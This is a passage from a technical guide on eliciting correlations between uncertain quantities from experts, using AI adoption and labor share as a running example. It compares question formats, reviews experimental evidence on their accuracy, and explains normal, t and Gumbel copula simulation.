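For an event with a 10% probability, such as a labor share below 53%, high dependence on another event raises the probability to 55%, medium to 23% and low to 14.5%. The economist's figure, given adoption above 60%, is 32%, between medium and high. The scale has no level for negative dependence, so an expert who expects voters to resist automation would have no level to choose, though the omission may be reasonable for two mistakes by one operator.

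With both scales, the analyst has to translate ordinary words into numbers, and two experts who say "slightly" may not mean the same thing. Van der Gaag and colleagues reduced this problem by printing numbers beside the words, so experts can see how the analyst will read each label.

### Comparing two cases

In a concordance question, the expert estimates a probability instead of a correlation coefficient. In Clemen and Reilly's example, it is the probability that the lighter of two randomly chosen men is also the shorter. For the indicators, the analyst could ask: "Pick two OECD countries at random. If country A has higher AI adoption than country B in 2030, how likely is A to also have the higher labor share?"

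An answer of 50% means no relationship. In general, if P is the answer,

τ = 2P − 1, and under a normal copula r = sin(πτ/2).

An answer of one third gives a tau of −1/3 and an r of −0.5. The probability would be the same if the question started from labor share instead of adoption, because either country is equally likely to be higher on either indicator. Confusing the two conditional probabilities therefore doesn't change the result here.

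Analysts should not copy the question wording that Werner and colleagues print for this format and that *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* repeats. It supposes that x is greater than y in a draw from one population, and asks how likely the same is in an independent draw from another. Applied here, it would compare adoption with labor share inside one country, such as 40% with 57%, which is irrelevant to how the two indicators are related. Because the draws are independent, the first also gives no information about the second. The economist's marginals put adoption above labor share in roughly 15% of futures, so that would be her correct answer to the faulty question. The formula would turn it into a tau of −0.7, even if she thought the two indicators only weakly related. The mathematical definition that Werner and colleagues give beside the question is correct.

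The main difficulty is that the method needs a population of cases. Clemen and Reilly give the example of an endangered species of tree frog. If only one population of the frogs exists, an expert asked how its size depends on temperature has to imagine two separate populations, each with its own size and temperature. Clemen and Reilly consider the method less useful for one-time events such as an extinction. A forecast for the United States in 2030 has the same problem, and every possible substitute for a population of cases has drawbacks.

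Countries are the easiest to imagine, but they will all face much the same AI technology in 2030. In the earlier example, high adoption raised the chance of a low labor share to 62% only because it was a sign of strong AI. If the same holds in every country, comparing two countries in the same year would show no relationship between adoption and labor share, since AI is equally strong in both. The correct concordance probability for countries would be 50%, and an analyst who used it for the national forecast would miss the main reason to expect dependence.

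Industries have the same problem, and their labor shares also differ for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, an oil refinery pays a smaller share of its income in wages than a hair salon does. Asking about changes since 2025 instead of levels would remove much of that difference.

A question about possible futures fits the forecast best: "Imagine two versions of the United States at the end of 2030, each of which could happen given what you know today. Adoption is higher in version A. How likely is labor share to be higher in A too?" This is as abstract as the question about frogs, but the analyst can make it more concrete by drawing two adoption values from the economist's marginal distribution, say 28% and 60%, and asking her how likely the future with 60% is to have the higher labor share. If her beliefs follow a normal copula with a correlation of −0.5, she should say 15%. For 38% and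 42%, she should say about 45%. The average of her answers over many random pairs estimates the concordance probability, which is one third in this case. A stable average takes several questions, however, so the method loses the advantage of asking only one.

An economic model could also generate the futures, with values for both indicators. But an expert who counts concordant pairs in the model's output is reporting how strongly the indicators are related in the model, not her own judgment of how strongly they are related, unless she first decides which futures she finds believable.

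### The same side of the medians

The analyst can ask for the quadrant probability without referring to a population. They start from the medians the economist has already given and ask, "You think adoption is equally likely to end above or below 40%, and labor share above or below 57%. How likely is it that both end above those values or both end below them?"

Werner and colleagues credit this version of the question to Fackler in 1991, and report that Kruskal called the measure "perhaps the simplest measure of association" in 1958. If the answer is Q, then 2Q − 1 is Blomqvist's beta, which ranges from −1 to 1 like a rank correlation. Under a normal copula, r = sin(π(Q − 1/2)), so the economist, whose r is −0.5, should answer one third. She would give the same number for the chance that labor share ends above its median if adoption does, because the two indicators are as likely to both end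 above their medians as to both end below them.

Under a normal copula, Q also equals the concordance probability for two possible futures. An analyst with time to ask both questions can compare the answers. A large gap means either that the expert misunderstood one of the questions or that a normal copula does not describe her beliefs.

Psychologists have found that people judging whether two things go together pay too much attention to cases where both are present and too little to cases where both are absent. They call this the cell A strategy, after the upper-left cell of a two-by-two table. Smedslund found it in 1963 in medical staff judging how symptoms and diseases were related. An expert who thinks only of futures where adoption and labor share are both high might answer one sixth instead of one third, which would turn a correlation of −0.5 into −0.87. Asking her to fill in all four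 cells prevents this mistake. In the economist's case, the cells are one sixth for both high, one sixth for both low, and one third for each of the two mixed cells.

The quadrant question does not measure how the two indicators are related at the extremes. With a quadrant probability of one third, the chance that adoption ends above 60% while labor share ends below 53% can be anywhere from 0% to 10%, the same range the marginals alone allow. The 3.2% figure comes from the normal copula.

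### Joint probability of two thresholds

The analyst can ask about that combination directly: "How likely is it that, at the end of 2030, more than 60% of businesses use AI and labor share is below 53%?"

Asking experts for the probability of a joint scenario gives that probability directly, whereas most other formats in this section need a model to calculate it from the answer. The question can also cover three indicators, for which pairwise correlations do not determine the joint probability without a further assumption. People can later check whether the scenario occurred, although a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 3% was a good forecast.

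The analyst converts the answer to a correlation by finding the normal copula that gives the same joint probability. An answer of 1% implies independence, 3% gives an r of −0.46, and 5% gives −0.74, so a difference that many people would treat as rounding changes a moderate relationship into a strong one. The correlation is less sensitive to the answer when the thresholds are the medians. If P is the chance that both indicators end above their medians, r = sin(2π(P − 1/4)), and the economist's answer of one sixth gives −0.5.

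People tend to overestimate the probability that several things all happen. Lagnado and Sloman asked which was more likely, that a randomly chosen man has had more than one heart attack, or that he has had more than one heart attack and is over 55. Most participants chose the second, which cannot be more likely because it includes only some of the men in the first group. Age helps explain the heart attacks, and rapid AI adoption may similarly help explain a fall in labor share. An economist who gave a 10% chance to a labor share below 53% might then give 12% to high adoption together with a labor share below 53%. The analyst can catch this error by checking that her joint probability is no higher than either marginal.

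Some people also read "and" as "and then", so they give a conditional probability instead of a joint one. Suppose the economist believes labor share has a 40% chance of ending above its median if adoption does. This is a weak negative relationship, with an r of −0.31. If she gives 40% as the joint probability, it passes the check against the marginals because it is below the 50% limit, but it converts to an r of +0.81. She would probably notice the mistake if told that independence implies a joint probability of 25%.

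Werner and colleagues describe joint probabilities as cognitively complex and note that even independence is hard to express as one. To say that two indicators are unrelated, an expert has to multiply their marginal probabilities, whereas for a concordance or quadrant question the expert can just answer 50%.

### Ratios for further indicators

Adding public-service automation creates two more links. Questions with a growing list of conditions soon become difficult, as the airline pilot's session showed, so Morales Nápoles and colleagues have also tried asking for relative strength: "You gave a correlation of −0.5 between AI adoption and labor share. How strong is the relationship between public-service automation and labor share, as a multiple of that?"

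An answer of 0.5 gives a correlation of −0.25. The analyst can then calculate how much of it remains once adoption is known, which is the quantity that some Bayesian networks require. Let a be the correlation of adoption with labor share, b that of automation with labor share, and c that of adoption with automation. Under a normal copula, the remaining correlation is

(b − ac) / √((1 − a²)(1 − c²)).

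With adoption held fixed, the correlation between automation in government and labor share is −0.29 if adoption and automation are unrelated. If adoption and automation have a correlation of 0.5, the result is exactly zero, because automation would have a correlation of −0.25 with labor share if the two were related only through adoption. An expert who says "half as strong" may therefore be implying, without realizing it, that automation in government has no link of its own with labor share.

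The earlier answers also limit the ratio. With a = −0.5 and c = 0.5, it can be anywhere between −1 and 2. With a = −0.8 and c = 0.8, it must be between 0.35 and 1.25. Showing experts these limits keeps their answers coherent but makes the question less intuitive. Analysts should ask about the strongest correlation first, because a ratio to a correlation near zero could be very large or change sign with a small error. Werner and colleagues report that experts who are asked for the ratio often think of the separate correlations anyway, and analysts cannot prevent this.

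### Bets that trace a contour

The last format asks for no probabilities at all. Abbas, Budescu and Gu proposed in 2010 that experts choose between bets with the same prize. The analyst offers the economist two:

- She wins $100 if adoption ends at or below 40%, whatever happens to labor share.
- She wins $100 if adoption ends at or below 50% and labor share ends at or above 55%.

The first bet has a 50% chance of winning, because 40% is her median. If she prefers the second, the analyst makes that bet harder to win by raising the labor-share threshold to 57%. If she then prefers the first, the analyst lowers the threshold to 56%. The offers continue until she is indifferent between the bets. If she is not indifferent after a fixed number of rounds, the analyst takes the midpoint of the remaining interval.

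The two bets must have the same probability of winning when the expert is indifferent between them. The combination of 50% adoption and the final labor-share threshold therefore lies on a contour, a line of points with the same joint probability, here 50%. Repeating the procedure with 60% adoption gives another point on that contour, and starting from a different first bet gives a new contour. With enough contours, the analyst has the joint distribution and can calculate any measure of dependence from it without assuming a copula.

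However, the choices have to be precise. If 50% is the economist's 0.75 quantile for adoption, she should be indifferent at a labor share of 56.4%. The threshold would be 55.7% under independence and 57% if higher adoption always meant a lower labor share. The thresholds for perfect negative and perfect positive dependence are only two percentage points apart, so a slightly careless choice can change the result a lot.

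The method also assumes that $100 is worth the same to the expert in every future. An economist who worries about her own salary might value the money more if labor share falls. She would then accept the second bet only at a lower threshold, and the analyst would underestimate the strength of the negative relationship she believes in.

The table lists each format and the answer the economist should give if her beliefs match a normal copula with r = −0.5. In the conversions, ρ is Spearman's rho and τ is Kendall's tau. The last three rows are the conditional formats.

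| Format | Question | Her answer | Conversion | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rank correlation | What is Spearman's rho between adoption and labor share? | −0.48 | r = 2 sin(πρ/6) | She knows the measure; the relationship doesn't change direction |
| Verbal scale | How strong is the relationship, from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive)? | 2 or 3 | ρ = (S − 4)/3 | Words are evenly spaced, and the end points mean perfect dependence |
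| Concordance | If adoption is higher in future A than in B, how likely is labor share to be higher in A? | 1/3 | τ = 2P − 1; r = sin(πτ/2) | The cases compared represent the uncertainty in the forecast |
| Quadrant | How likely are both to end on the same side of their medians? | 1/3 | r = sin(π(Q − 1/2)) | Normal copula, for anything beyond the medians |
| Joint probability | How likely are both to end above their medians? | 1/6 | r = sin(2π(P − 1/4)) | Normal copula, unless the joint probability is all the analyst needs |
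| Correlation ratio | How strong is automation's link with labor share, as a multiple of adoption's? | 0.5 for a correlation of −0.25 | b = ratio × a | The first correlation is accurate and not near zero |
| Bets | At what labor-share threshold are the two bets equally attractive? | 56.4% | Equal joint probability at both points | The prize is worth the same in every future |
| Conditional quantile | If adoption is 60%, what is your median for labor share? | 55% | r = score of answer / score of condition | Normal copula |
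| Expected conditional quantile | If adoption is at its 0.9 quantile, at what quantile do you expect labor share on average? | 0.31 | ρ = (answer − 0.5)/(q − 0.5) | Expected rank changes linearly |
| Conditional exceedance | If adoption is above its median, how likely is labor share to be above its own? | 1/3 | r = sin(π(P − 1/2)) | Normal copula |

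## How accurate the different question formats are

Experts make errors when they answer, so the same expert's answers can imply different correlations in different formats. A few experiments have tried to find out which format produces the smallest errors. Researchers usually choose quantities whose correlation they can calculate from data. They convert each participant's answer to a correlation and measure the error as its absolute difference from the correlation in the data. They also check whether the answers are coherent, meaning that some joint distribution could produce them.

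Errors measured this way can arise because participants don't know how closely two quantities are related, or because they know but fail to express it in the format. Only the second kind of error is due to the format. Testing every format on the same people helps to tell the two apart, because the participants' knowledge stays roughly the same while the format changes.

### Three formats with the same error

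Clemen and Reilly ran a pilot experiment of this kind in November 1997 with 58 students at Babson College, 30 MBA students and 28 business undergraduates. All had learned about correlation. The students answered questions about monthly returns on three pairs of investments. For each return they saw a histogram, the mean, the standard deviation and the deciles, but no scatter plot of two returns together. After practising on the heights and weights of male MBA students, they estimated the correlation directly for each pair, and also gave a concordance probability and an expected conditional quantile.

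The table shows the average answer in each format after conversion to a correlation, with the average error of the individual students in brackets.

| Monthly returns | Correlation in 20 years of data | Direct correlation | Concordance | Expected conditional quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 and Dow Jones | 0.95 | 0.81 (0.19) | 0.78 (0.18) | 0.77 (0.22) |
| Chrysler and an index of car companies | 0.74 | 0.62 (0.22) | 0.61 (0.26) | 0.66 (0.20) |
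| Chrysler and Eli Lilly, a drug company | 0.17 | 0.25 (0.32) | 0.09 (0.31) | 0.21 (0.31) |
| Average error, all pairs | | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The three formats were equally accurate, and Clemen and Reilly do not claim that any is superior. Werner and colleagues cite the paper among those that found direct estimation more accurate, but its figures do not support this. Students did rate the formats differently for difficulty, giving the direct question 3.0 on a seven-point scale and the other two about 3.8. Since the same students made errors of the same size in three quite different formats, their accuracy was probably limited mainly by how little they knew about the returns. Only 14 of them had any experience in the securities industry.

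An average error of 0.24 is large. Answering 0.5 for every pair would have given an average error of 0.34, and answering 0.74 every time would have given 0.26, though nobody could have known in advance that 0.74 was the best constant answer. On average, the students still put the pairs in the right order in all three formats.

For Chrysler and Eli Lilly, the typical student's concordance answer was off by 0.31, but the average answer was off by only 0.08. Some students were much too high and others much too low, so averaging would remove most of the error. For the two stock indexes, the typical student was off by 0.18 and the average answer was 0.17 too low. Nearly everyone underestimated the relationship, so averaging would not help.

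### Six formats compared

In 2000, Clemen and colleagues followed this with two larger comparisons of six formats. According to a review by Werner and colleagues, the participants were MBA students with basic training in statistics, and the questions were about heights and weights, individual stocks and stock indexes. The results for five of the formats, as reported in the review, are below.

| Format | Accuracy against data | Coherence |
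|---|---|---|
| Direct correlation | Most accurate | Not prone to inconsistent answers |
| Seven-point verbal scale | Good | Good |
| Concordance | Reasonable | Rarely incoherent |
| Conditional probability | Fourth of six | Among the least coherent |
| Joint probability | Least accurate | Often implied an impossible correlation |

The students also found the direct question easier than the alternatives and rated conditional and joint probabilities the most difficult. Their direct answers varied less than the correlations calculated from the other formats.

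These results are compatible with those of the 1997 pilot, which compared direct correlation only with concordance and the expected conditional quantile. The pilot did not test joint and conditional probabilities, the two formats that did worst in 2000. The evidence against them is therefore stronger than the evidence that direct correlation beats concordance.

Part of the difference arises when the answers are converted to correlations. Suppose an expert's beliefs match a normal copula with a correlation of 0.5, but each probability she gives is five percentage points too high. Her concordance probability is then 71.7% instead of 66.7%, which converts to a correlation of 0.63. A conditional probability at the medians gives the same result. Her joint probability that both quantities end above their medians is 38.3% instead of 33.3%, which converts to 0.74, so the error in the correlation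 is almost twice as large. But conversion cannot explain why conditional probabilities did worse than concordance, because the two are equally sensitive to such errors. Experts probably make more of the mistakes described earlier, such as swapping the condition and the event, when they answer conditional questions.

Participants also give coherent answers more easily when asked directly for a correlation, but this is little evidence that they understand it. For a single pair, every number from −1 to 1 is a possible correlation, so a participant who has no idea what −0.5 means can still give a coherent answer. It is much easier to give an incoherent joint probability. For example, the probability that two quantities both end below their 0.7 quantiles must lie between 40% and 70%, and is 49% if they are independent. An answer of 35% looks like a modest negative relationship but is impossible.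 With several pairs, directly stated correlations can also contradict each other.

Moskowitz and Sarin, whose 1983 work Werner and colleagues summarize, found similar inconsistencies in conditional probabilities. Their experts did much better when given a joint probability table to fill in. Suppose the economist says that if adoption ends above 40%, her median, there is a 30% chance that the non-labor share will exceed 47%, her 0.9 quantile. Filling in a table, she would see that this implies a 15% chance of both happening, which is impossible because she gave the non-labor share only a 10% chance of exceeding 47%.

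| | Non-labor share up to 47% | Above 47% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption up to 40% | 55% | −5% | 50% |
| Adoption above 40% | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| Total | 90% | 10% | 100% |

The expert gives high adoption a 50% probability, so her 30% chance of a non-labor share above 47% given high adoption implies a 15% chance of both. But she gave a non-labor share above 47% only a 10% chance overall, which would leave -5% for the cell without high adoption. Her conditional answer therefore cannot exceed 20%. The table shows her this contradiction immediately, but it does not correct an answer that is possible and wrong.

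*Evaluation of elicitation methods to quantify Bayes linear models* (Revie, Bedford and Walls, 2010) examines elicitation for a different kind of model, one that uses expected values instead of full probability distributions. Werner and colleagues report that asking for the correlation directly was again more accurate and more coherent than the other formats, and that participants found it less of a burden.

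The bets that trace a contour have had a more limited test. Abbas, Budescu and Gu asked graduate students about the heights and weights of people in their university cohort and paid them for honest and accurate answers. They concluded that the method was reasonable in difficulty and accuracy. But height and weight are about the easiest pair to judge, because everyone has seen thousands of people.

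Practitioners have not followed the experiments closely when choosing question formats. Werner and colleagues collected 53 published risk and decision analyses in which experts judged dependence. About 61% of the models were Bayesian networks, which analysts filled in mainly with conditional probabilities and verbal scales. A conditional probability can go straight into such a network, whereas a correlation first needs an assumption about the copula. Avoiding a doubtful conversion may be worth the loss of accuracy from a more difficult question.

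### The Alabama air-pollution experiment

The experiments described so far covered one pair of quantities at a time. Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, tested how well people can describe a network of several linked quantities. They built two models from data on monthly sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations in five zones of Alabama and on the concentration of fine particles in the air at one monitoring site. The first model used the correlations in the real data, which were all positive. The second had the same marginal distributions but different correlations, one of them negative.

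Nine graduate students with formal training in statistics and five researchers took part in December 2011. A week before a half-day workshop, the experimenters gave them two large data sets generated from the models. They also told the participants that both data sets followed a normal copula. Each participant then used one question format for one model and the other format for the second model.

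The exceedance questions first conditioned on emissions in one zone, then added zones until all five were included. In the correlation format, participants gave a rank correlation for the first zone and a ratio to it for each of the others.

The average error per link was 0.23 for correlations and ratios on the real-data model, and between 0.43 and 0.49 for the other three combinations of model and format. An analysis of variance gave a p-value of 0.0016 for the hypothesis that all four averages were equal. That overstates the evidence somewhat, because the analysis treats the 49 estimates in each combination as independent when they came from only seven people.

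The result changed when Morales-Nápoles and colleagues measured accuracy on the model as a whole, using the distance between each person's complete set of correlations and the true set. A distance of 0 means the sets are identical, and 1 is the maximum. Exceedance questions had the smaller average distance on both the real-data model (0.49 against 0.52) and the altered model (0.69 against 0.75), but these differences were not statistically significant.

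The individual results explain much of the disagreement between the two measures. On the real-data model, the three best participants (with distances of 0.13, 0.25 and 0.29) and the two worst (0.88 and 0.91) had all used correlations and ratios. The distances for exceedance questions varied less, and were all between 0.35 and 0.72. With seven people in each group, one or two of them could have changed which format had the better average.

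This seems to conflict with the finding by Clemen and colleagues that direct correlations vary less than other answers. The ratios may be the reason, because an expert who misjudges the first correlation carries that error into every link she expresses as a multiple of it, while separate correlations would each have their own error.

Participants in the experiment did much worse with the altered correlations, at least in the correlation format, although they received the same kind of information about both models. They could have calculated the answers from the data sets, so most probably relied at least partly on what they expected pollution to do. Morales-Nápoles and colleagues note that the real-data model made more physical sense, and a negative link between emissions and particles is hard to accept even when it is in the data.

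Participants tended to make larger errors on links that involved more conditions, particularly when they answered exceedance questions about the real-data model, where the correlation between error size and number of conditions was 0.35. This fits the airline pilot's difficulties with his long list of conditions.

### Does training explain the conflicting results?

Kadane and Wolfson, and Morgan, Henrion and Small, consider it unreliable to ask experts for correlations directly. In their review, Werner and colleagues cite Gokhale and Press's scatter-plot study in support of this view. They attribute the more favourable results in other experiments to the participants knowing enough statistics.

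Training alone can't explain the conflict, because the MBA students for whom direct correlation worked best had only basic training, while the people who are said to have struggled with scatter plots were statisticians.

A better explanation is that the two sides are making different claims. Clemen and colleagues showed that direct correlation was the best of six formats, while the sceptics say that it is not good enough. Both can be true, because a format can match or beat its rivals and still have errors that many analysts would find unacceptable, as the pilot's average error of 0.24 suggests.

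Judging a plot is also a different task from recalling how two familiar quantities behave. Meyer, Taieb and Flascher concluded in 1997 that people who look at a scatter plot judge how far the points depart from a perfect relationship. This can mislead them, because the scatter shrinks slowly as the correlation rises. In a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, the vertical spread of the points around the line is still 60% of what it would be with no correlation. A viewer who mistook the 40% reduction for the correlation would answer 0.4. The students in the Babson pilot saw no scatter plots, so their low answers for the stock indexes must have another cause.

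Clemen and colleagues found that training in a particular format and experience with the quantities each improved performance somewhat. In the Alabama experiment, all the participants had relevant backgrounds, but after answering the same questions one had a distance of 0.13 and another 0.91.

Feedback may matter more than training. Werner and colleagues mention weather forecasters, who judge correlations often and soon see what happened. They also mention experiments by Wunderlich and colleagues in which people learned to track changing correlations when they received frequent feedback. An economist can learn in an afternoon of training that a correlation of −0.5 explains a quarter of the variance, but she could learn whether AI adoption and labor share have that correlation only by seeing how the two move many times.

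Practice can also make up for a format's difficulty. The experts in the joint European and American nuclear studies became familiar with conditional exceedance questions, which MBA students in the 2000 experiments found among the hardest. A ranking of formats based on newcomers may not apply to people who have spent a day learning one of them.

### When an error of 0.25 matters

Whether errors of this size are acceptable depends on how the analyst will use the correlation. Clemen and Reilly tested this on an invented case in which the owner of a small airline considers buying a used aircraft. The profit depends on the ticket price, the hours flown, the share of seats filled and the operating cost, with four nonzero correlations among them. They tried every combination of raising each correlation by 0.25, lowering it by 0.25 or leaving it unchanged, and discarded five of the 81 combinations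 because no joint distribution could have those correlations.

In half of the remaining 76 cases, the expected profit stayed within 7% of the original figure and its standard deviation within 13%. In 80% of them, the expected profit stayed within 13% and the standard deviation within 22%. The owner would usually make the same decision even if the correlation were badly judged. Ignoring dependence altogether left the expected profit almost unchanged at about $12,400 but raised the standard deviation from $20,206 to $23,628.

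The probability of a joint scenario is much more sensitive to errors in the correlation. If the true correlation between adoption and the non-labor share is 0.5 in a normal copula, the chance that both pass their 10% thresholds is 3.2%. An expert who says 0.25 would imply 1.9%, and one who says 0.75 would imply 5.1%. Each has made an error of typical size, but their implied probabilities differ by a factor of more than two and a half. Both are still closer to the truth than the 1% that independence implies.

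The experiments score a format by how well it recovers a correlation. This understates the accuracy of joint probabilities when the analyst wants the joint probability itself, because the five-point error that became an error of 0.24 in the correlation would then remain a five-point error. The tendency to overestimate how often several things happen together would still be a problem.

### From stock returns to AI indicators

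Because most of the experiments tested simple, familiar relationships, Werner and colleagues treat the evidence for asking experts directly for a correlation as suggestive rather than conclusive. AI adoption and labor share differ from heights, weights and stock returns in several ways that are relevant to these results.

The participants were judging relationships they could have learned from experience. Twenty years of monthly returns give about 240 observations of how two stocks move together, and somebody who follows the market will have absorbed part of that pattern. The Census series on AI adoption is still short and has mostly risen, so an economist can learn little from it about whether labor share falls when adoption is unexpectedly high. She has to estimate the correlation by reasoning about mechanisms, and none of these experiments tested that.

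She will not receive useful feedback soon either. The standard error of a correlation near zero is roughly 1/√(n − 1) with n independent observations, so 17 observations are needed for a correlation of 0.5 to be twice its standard error. If the observations are yearly changes in national indicators, collecting them takes until the 2040s, whereas a weather forecaster gets 17 outcomes in less than three weeks. The relationship may also change in the meantime as AI systems change.

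The experiments also suit asking for a correlation directly because their quantities have simple relationships. For example, weight tends to increase with height across the whole range. The economist's colleague expects labor share to be highest at moderate adoption, so conditional questions at several adoption levels would probably be more accurate for this colleague, even if they are harder and produce more contradictions.

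The participants were also different, as Werner and colleagues note that many studies use students because experts are expensive. *Prior knowledge elicitation* explains that this is hard to change because a proper test needs highly skilled people to carry out complex tasks with unfamiliar tools, and enough of these people to outweigh large differences between individuals. Surveys about AI may include both economists who run regressions every week and lawyers who have never used a correlation, and the best format may not be the same for both groups.

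The findings about coherence should carry over to AI indicators better than the accuracy ranking. A joint probability cannot exceed either of its marginals, whether the subject is height or public-service automation, and people give answers that break this rule because of how the question works. If anything, they should make this mistake more often with AI indicators, since they know fewer facts that would help them notice a wrong answer. The remedies, a table or a calculated range of possible answers, do not depend on the subject either.

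Asking in more than one format is sensible when nobody knows which is best. Clemen and colleagues found that averaging one person's answers from several formats can improve accuracy, although *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* reports that adding experts generally helps much more than adding formats. Clemen and Reilly recommend using one format to check another. Suppose the economist gives a Spearman's rho of −0.3. In a normal copula this means that, of two possible futures, the one with higher adoption has a 40% chance of also having the higher labor share. The analyst can ask whether she agrees. If she says 25% is closer to what she believes, her rho should be about −0.69, so at least one of her answers does not express her view. For stock returns the analyst could check both answers against data, but for AI indicators only the economist can decide between them, by going back to her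 reasons for expecting the two indicators to be related.

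## Turning the answers into a joint distribution

An expert's answers about three indicators might consist of twelve numbers: three quantiles for each indicator and one correlation for each pair. Specifying a joint distribution takes many more, so the analyst supplies the rest by choosing a copula. The normal copula, which most of the conversions so far have assumed, is the simplest choice, but it has a known weakness at the extremes, where the disempowerment scenario lies.

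### Simulating futures with a normal copula

Analysts usually work with a joint distribution by simulating it. A computer draws many possible futures, each with a value for every indicator, and the analyst counts how many show the combination of interest.

Suppose the economist gives Spearman rank correlations of 0.48 between AI adoption and the non-labor share of income, 0.38 between adoption and public-service automation, and 0.29 between the non-labor share and automation. These answers, like her marginals, are invented. The simulation then has four steps.

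1. Convert each rank correlation ρ to a correlation between normal scores with r = 2 sin(πρ/6). This gives 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30.
2. Draw three independent numbers e₁, e₂ and e₃ from the standard normal distribution and mix them into scores that have these correlations: z₁ = e₁, z₂ = 0.50e₁ + 0.87e₂ and z₃ = 0.40e₁ + 0.12e₂ + 0.91e₃.
3. Turn each score into a rank between 0 and 1, which is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it.
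4. Read the value at that rank off the indicator's marginal distribution.

Draws of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.1 give scores of 1.20, 0.95 and 0.44, and ranks of 0.88, 0.83 and 0.67. On the economist's marginals, these ranks correspond to a future in which about 59% of firms use AI, 46% of income goes to someone other than workers, and software does about 19% of government work.

All three indicators pass their 10% thresholds (60%, 47% and 30%) in 1.06% of futures, about ten times the 0.1% expected if the indicators were independent. A run of 100,000 futures should therefore contain about 1,060 of them, give or take about 30. A run of 1,000 should contain about eleven but could easily contain five or seventeen, so rare combinations need long runs. The same futures can also be used to estimate other probabilities, such as the 23% chance that at least one indicator passes its threshold.

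Each score on its own follows a standard normal distribution, so step 4 returns exactly the marginals the economist gave. If she later revises her forecast for adoption, the analyst repeats only that step. *Multivariate normal copula*, a worked example for the elicitation software SHELF, uses the same copula to join the marginals for the shares of patients who drop out at two centres of a clinical trial.

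### Answers that cannot all hold

Step 2 fails if the correlations contradict one another. In the simplest case, if one quantity moves perfectly with a second, and the second with a third, then the first and third must also move perfectly together (Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues, 2025, *Structured Expert Elicitation of Dependence Between River Tributaries Using Nonparametric Bayesian Networks*). Weaker correlations also constrain each other, though less obviously.

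Suppose the economist's answers had converted to 0.8 between adoption and each of the other two indicators, and to 0.1 between the non-labor share and automation. If a and c are the first two correlations, the remaining one must lie within

ac ± √((1 − a²)(1 − c²)),

which is 0.64 ± 0.36, or between 0.28 and 1. Her answer of 0.1 is impossible. To see why, take the sum z₂ + z₃ − 1.6z₁. Its variance would be 1 + 1 + 1.6² + 2 × 0.1 − 4 × 1.6 × 0.8 = −0.36, and no quantity has a negative variance.

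A table of correlations is positive definite if every weighted sum of the scores has a positive variance, except the sum with all weights zero. A computer can test a table of any size. A table with three correlations a, b and c passes if 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c² is above zero. Here it is −0.16, so the table fails.

The analyst should run the test after converting the rank correlations, because the conversion can make a valid set invalid. For example, rank correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.29 pass, but their converted values of 0.813, 0.813 and 0.303 narrowly fail. No normal copula therefore has the original rank correlations, although another copula might.

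Software can prevent contradictions by showing experts the permitted range as they answer. In July 2022, Rongen and colleagues asked seven specialists in hydrology and flood risk how the flood peaks of ten tributaries of the river Meuse were related. The program Matlatzinca limited each correlation to values consistent with the earlier ones and displayed the conditional probabilities it implied. All seven produced a valid table of 45 correlations. Analysts can instead show the range only after the expert has answered, as they did in the airline session.

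If the analyst finds a contradiction after the session, they can repair the table or go back to the expert. Raising the 0.1 to 0.28 puts the chance that all three indicators end above their medians at 29.5%. Keeping the 0.1 and lowering both 0.8s to 0.74 gives 26.6%. Both repairs put the correlations at the limit of what is possible, where any two indicators determine the third exactly. With the 0.28, for example, z₂ + z₃ always equals 1.6z₁. Hardly any economist believes that, so a repair should stop some way inside the limit. Multiplying all three correlations by 0.9 gives 0.72, 0.72 and 0.09, which is valid and leaves each indicator some uncertainty of its own.

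Going back to the expert may reveal that she answered a different question. An economist who thinks the non-labor share and automation are both closely tied to adoption might say 0.1 because she sees little connection between them once adoption is known. If so, the overall correlation between the two is 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.36, or 0.68, and the chance that all three indicators end above their medians is 33%. Neither repair would have come close to these values. Repair is therefore best kept for small contradictions that come from rounding, or for cases where the expert is no longer available.

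### How often extremes occur together

A valid table of correlations still leaves the choice of copula family open. Families differ most in their tails, and the usual summary of this difference is the coefficient of upper tail dependence. For two indicators X and Y it is

λ = the limit, as u approaches 1, of P(Y is above its u-quantile, given that X is above its own).

If λ is zero, the chance that Y is extreme when X is extreme falls towards zero as the thresholds become more extreme. If λ is 0.4, that chance stays at roughly 40% or more, however extreme X is. A lower-tail coefficient describes very low values in the same way.

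The normal copula has λ = 0 for every correlation below 1, but two common alternatives, the t copula and the Gumbel copula, allow λ above 0. The t copula takes its dependence from the multivariate t distribution, which resembles the normal but produces extreme values more often. The Gumbel copula makes high values more strongly dependent than low ones. The table gives the chance that the non-labor share is in its top half, top 10% and so on, given that adoption is in the same top fraction of its own distribution. All three copulas have a Kendall's tau of one third, which corresponds to the normal correlation of 0.5 in earlier examples. The t copula has four degrees of freedom (fewer would mean stronger tail dependence).

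| Copula | Top half | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 1% | Limit λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 50% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0 |
| Normal | 66.7% | 32.4% | 24.4% | 12.9% | 0 |
| t, four degrees of freedom | 66.7% | 38.4% | 33.9% | 28.8% | 25.3% |
| Gumbel | 66.6% | 46.0% | 43.6% | 41.7% | 41.3% |

Questions about medians cannot distinguish the three copulas. They differ by up to 14 percentage points at the 10% thresholds, and at the 1% thresholds the Gumbel figure is three times the normal one. Even so, the normal copula is still far from independence at these levels. Its tail dependence coefficient of zero describes a limit that it approaches slowly, and few decisions depend on events rarer than 1%.

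The gap between the two copulas' estimates widens with three indicators. If every pair has a tau of one third, the chance that all three pass their 10% thresholds is 1.6% with the normal copula and 3.5% with a Gumbel copula.

To produce joint extremes with the t copula, the computer divides all three scores by the same random number after step 2. This number is usually near 1 but occasionally much smaller, and then all the scores become extreme together. They keep their signs, so opposite extremes also become more common. When adoption is in its top 10%, the non-labor share is in its bottom 10% in 3.8% of futures, compared with 0.7% under the normal copula. The t copula would suit an economist who thinks a breakthrough in AI would push labor share a long way but isn't sure in which direction. The Gumbel copula would suit one who expects extremely high adoption to bring an extreme loss of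 labor income, but thinks very low adoption is less informative about labor income. Under the Gumbel copula, very low adoption comes with a similarly low non-labor share only 26% of the time.

### Eliciting the behaviour of extremes

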